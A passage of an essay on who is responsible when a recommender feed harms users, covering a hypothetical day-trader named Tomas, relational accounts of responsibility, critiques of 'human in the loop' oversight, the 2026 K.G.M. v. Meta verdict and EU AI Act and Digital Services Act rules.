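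Requiring that outcomes be traceable to a person does more to ensure that the person understands the system than that they can control it. A company could appoint an ethics officer who understands the feed perfectly but has no power to change its reward. Outcomes would then be traceable to the officer, and the company would have created a crumple zone in advance by appointing someone who could be blamed for what they couldn't control.

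None of these writers blames the software, and some philosophers think blaming it would be a mistake in principle. Kropp and Renner report that Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2019) find accountability only in a triad of users, designers and artefacts. The artefacts help to cause the outcome, but only the humans have intentions, since "AI is computational whereas intentions are not". Kropp and Renner reply that people often act automatically too. That is fair, but it doesn't justify blaming the feed, which can't compensate Tomas or decide to pursue something other than watch time. Whatever is true of future systems, blaming this one would only take attention away from people who can do both.

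### Can a company disappear into the network?

Relational accounts start from the connections between people and technology. Fuchsberger and Frauenberger root responsibility in these connections and treat it as something that people and technologies do together. It begins when people fund and develop an idea, and continues while people design the product, use it and adapt it to their own ends.

Kropp and Renner discuss a composite case about a boy called Noah, who learned to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic to protect his family. Over several years the habit became a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that senses stress and gives a gentle signal, so he can use what he learned in therapy before the urge takes over. The device may adjust its own thresholds as it collects data. Noah can't fully control his behaviour, his therapists don't fully understand the sensor,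 and the technicians don't treat Noah. If the wristband makes him more dependent, each of them will have contributed. Kropp and Renner conclude that it is ineffective to assign responsibility to separate components or to divide it up in advance.

A company's lawyers could use that conclusion. If responsibility belongs to the whole network, the company is one participant among millions, alongside Tomas, the broker, the people who made the clips and the phone. The participant with the most influence could then use the excuse that everyone shaped everyone else. Kropp and Renner see part of this danger, warning that therapists, technicians and families may each assume someone else will take responsibility.

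Shared causation is compatible with very unequal control, however. Two people can push the same car down a hill, and only one of them may have the key to the steering lock. For Tomas's app, the division looks like this:

| What someone has to decide | Who decides it | What Tomas can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective: what the app rewards | The company | Nothing, beyond complaining |
| The retraining schedule: when new behaviour changes the model | The company | Nothing, and his clicks go into the next round |
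| The measurements: what the app logs, and which harms anyone tests for | The company | Answer a survey if one appears |
| The means of exit: resetting the feed, turning off personalisation, taking his history elsewhere | The company, within the law | Use whatever exits exist, or leave |

The person and the system shape each other, but the company alone makes three of the four decisions. Kropp and Renner accept something similar when they write that people can deliberately change technology while technology can't change itself, and that the AI is not among the actors who authorise its use. They therefore advise that systems stay open to revision and that users keep the ability to decide without them, as pilots practise landing without an autopilot.

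Relational accounts are most useful for finding contributors whom a search for one culprit would miss, such as an investor who demanded growth. They are less useful for deciding how much responsibility each contributor bears, which depends on what each could have known and changed.

Companies can also spread responsibility by pointing to a person who checks the system. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the phrase "human in the loop" for suggesting safety without saying what the human does, and compare its use to greenwashing. In a control loop, such as an operator steering a remote robot, the operator receives information and sends back instructions. Many decision systems lack this two-way exchange, and the human only sees what the machine recommends. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that human-AI combinations did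 worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

The phrase can also be legally useful. Wilson and colleagues point out that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so involving a human, even briefly, may remove the protection. They quote the policy scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

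The paper accepts that some learning processes are loops, since people's feedback improves the model, but notes that nobody designed them to provide oversight. It also considers such systems far from consequential use. Feeds and chat assistants are a large exception, because both already learn from people's responses. Tomas was in the loop in this sense all year, but this gave him no more control over the app than a shopper has over a loyalty scheme.

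### How much of Tomas's loss did the feed cause?

The inaction baseline gives a way to approach the causal part of the case. Suppose researchers could follow 100 people like Tomas through the same year under different conditions, and count how many lost heavily:

- With the ordinary feed, and free to ask for more, 30 lose heavily.
- With a feed that never intensifies an interest, 10 do.
- With the ordinary feed but no button to ask for more, 12 do.

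With the feed's push, 30 people lose heavily, and without it 10 would. At least 20 of the 30 losses therefore needed the push. If Tomas is typical of the 30, the chance that he would have kept his money without the push is at least two in three, but nobody can tell whether he is one of those who would have lost it anyway.

Without the requests, there are 18 fewer losses. The two effects add up to 38, although there were only 30 losses. At least eight of them needed both the feed's push and the person's request, so they are counted in both effects. No experiment, however large, can determine a unique division of the loss between Tomas and the feed. A court that assigns percentages is making a judgment about fault that the data can't settle.

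The result also depends on what researchers count as inaction. They might compare Tomas's feed with a chronological one, with random clips, or with no app at all, in which case he might have found a trading forum. Negligence law instead compares what the company did with what a reasonably careful company would have done.

Even a perfect baseline would show only that the feed made a difference, and a good tutor makes a difference too. Further argument is needed to decide whether the influence was wrong, who inside the company should answer for it, and what Tomas is owed.

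In January he went looking for day trading, so it was reasonable to show him some. The feed then introduced trading with borrowed money, which the company could have limited because the danger is well known. His request in March is real evidence of what he wanted by then. It shifts some responsibility to him, but less than it would have in January, because the feed had helped produce the wish. By the summer he could see his losses every evening. He probably deserves some of the blame for those later losses, but the company deserves more for pushing beginners towards a known danger without checking what happened to them. The company alone has the duty to change the feed, because he can't.

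The balance would be different if he had been nine years old.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A jury in Los Angeles had to weigh such a history in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or by her first name, Kaley, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*, she alleged that compulsive use contributed to depression, anxiety, body-image difficulties and self-harm. Meta accepted that she had experienced mental-health difficulties but denied that Instagram was a substantial factor. As the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains, her lawyers blamed endless scrolling, autoplay, and recommendations that continuously selected material to hold her attention, rather than any one post or video.

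On 25 March 2026, the jurors answered yes to the same seven questions about Meta and YouTube, as recorded in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They found that each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm. They also found that each company knew or should have known of the danger to minors and that users wouldn't realise it, that it failed to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in causing her harm.

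The words "should have known" address much of the knowledge problem, because a company can't avoid liability by failing to investigate. "Substantial factor" covers harms with more than one cause. An attorney analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) stresses that a negligent company can be liable for a harm without being its sole cause.

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
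| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

No share of responsibility went to Kaley, her family, or TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed with the rest about liability, but only nine had to agree on each claim.

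On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies' requests for a new trial. The companies had relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), Kuhl held that the law doesn't cover the companies' own design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, Kaley, regardless of the content she saw there. Kuhl also upheld the punitive damages. She found evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety at Meta, according to passages quoted in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from Social Media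 Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed on 13 July. In ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), a Meta spokesperson repeated the company's view that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that one of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it isn't a social media platform.

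### Design or content?

Critics mostly dispute the distinction between a platform's design and the content it carries. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even if it had the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations. He concludes that these features do harm only through the content they deliver. Meta made a similar argument, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, saying that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms.

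The paint example shows that design isn't enough to cause harm by itself, but design could still contribute. The opposite experiment would keep every post but deliver them in one batch a day, with no autoplay or ranking, and compulsive use might fall sharply. If it did, Masnick's reasoning would imply that the content wasn't a cause either, which would leave the harm without a cause. As with Tomas and his feed, two things can both be causes even if neither produces the harm alone.

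Masnick's legal worry is harder to dismiss. Every website decides how to display what its users post, even if it only puts the newest first. If all such decisions count as design, Section 230 protects very little, and a small forum can't afford a five-week trial. Masnick quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publication "illusory". That line is hardest to draw for recommendations. Autoplay works the same way whatever plays next, but a recommender works by choosing content, so a complaint about its choices is partly a complaint about the content itself.

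Goldman (2026) also fears the scale of the liability, writing in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction* that it endangers the entire social media industry because thousands of claims are already pending. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* objects that the plaintiff's lawyers also got around free-speech protections by treating the platforms as defective products.

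Another objection is that Kaley had suffered earlier trauma, so nobody had cleanly proved what the platforms added. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* lists this among Goldman's possible grounds for appeal. Nobody can observe how she would have developed without Instagram. The jury didn't need to know that precisely, because a substantial factor can operate alongside others. But when jurors don't have to estimate that baseline, their decision depends heavily on their impression of the witnesses, and experiments on adults' political feeds are of little help in judging a child's mental health.

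### After the verdict

No second Los Angeles jury has tested these findings. The next trial was to hear the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, and that Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. during jury selection. According to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), Snap settled with both on 2 November, ending the case.

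In August, Meta agreed to pay a much larger sum, $17 billion, without a verdict. The agreement settles claims by 47 states and also requires Meta to add child-safety measures, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal puts the value of Meta's settlements with states and territories that month at up to $18 billion. Settlements can pay people and change products, which covers liability and part of the duty to put things right, but they do not establish who was to blame.

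Courts have not all ruled the same way. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but gives no immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A company can therefore be liable to a child who used its app but not, under the same kind of claim, to the school that dealt with the consequences.

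### What European law requires

The European Union relies more on duties that apply before anyone sues. Article 5 of its AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

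The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that wasn't the objective. It uses the word "purposefully", but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend it to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. A feed that learned to manipulate because it was rewarded for clicks could therefore fall under the ban. This would still be difficult to prove. Tomas would have to show that the feed's method was manipulative, which ordinary personalisation usually isn't, and that he wouldn't otherwise have traded with borrowed money. Showing the second requires the inaction baseline again, this time for one person.

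The bans took effect in February 2025, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover could be imposed from that August. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, but many governments missed the August deadline for appointing them. The Act does not give Tomas a claim for compensation. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that citizens' groups had already criticised the proposal for leaving claimants with a heavy burden of proving causation.

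The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use, and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the serious risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to mental health. The Act also forbids interfaces that manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

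The Act's firmest rules on control over Tomas's feed concern the means of exit. The Act also requires the company to look for some harms it might prefer not to measure. The company remains free to choose the feed's objective, subject to the duty to reduce risks.

Enforcement has begun with cases about design. TikTok Lite gave users points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for rewards. The Commission opened an investigation in April 2024, and in August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to offer Dutch users an easily accessible feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading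 verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not recommendations.

In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these could harm its users. This was not a final ruling, and TikTok rejected it. But the changes the Commission proposed, such as effective screen-time breaks and a different recommender, don't depend on proving who harmed whom. Someone like Tomas could benefit from them without having to show what he would have done if the feed hadn't influenced him.
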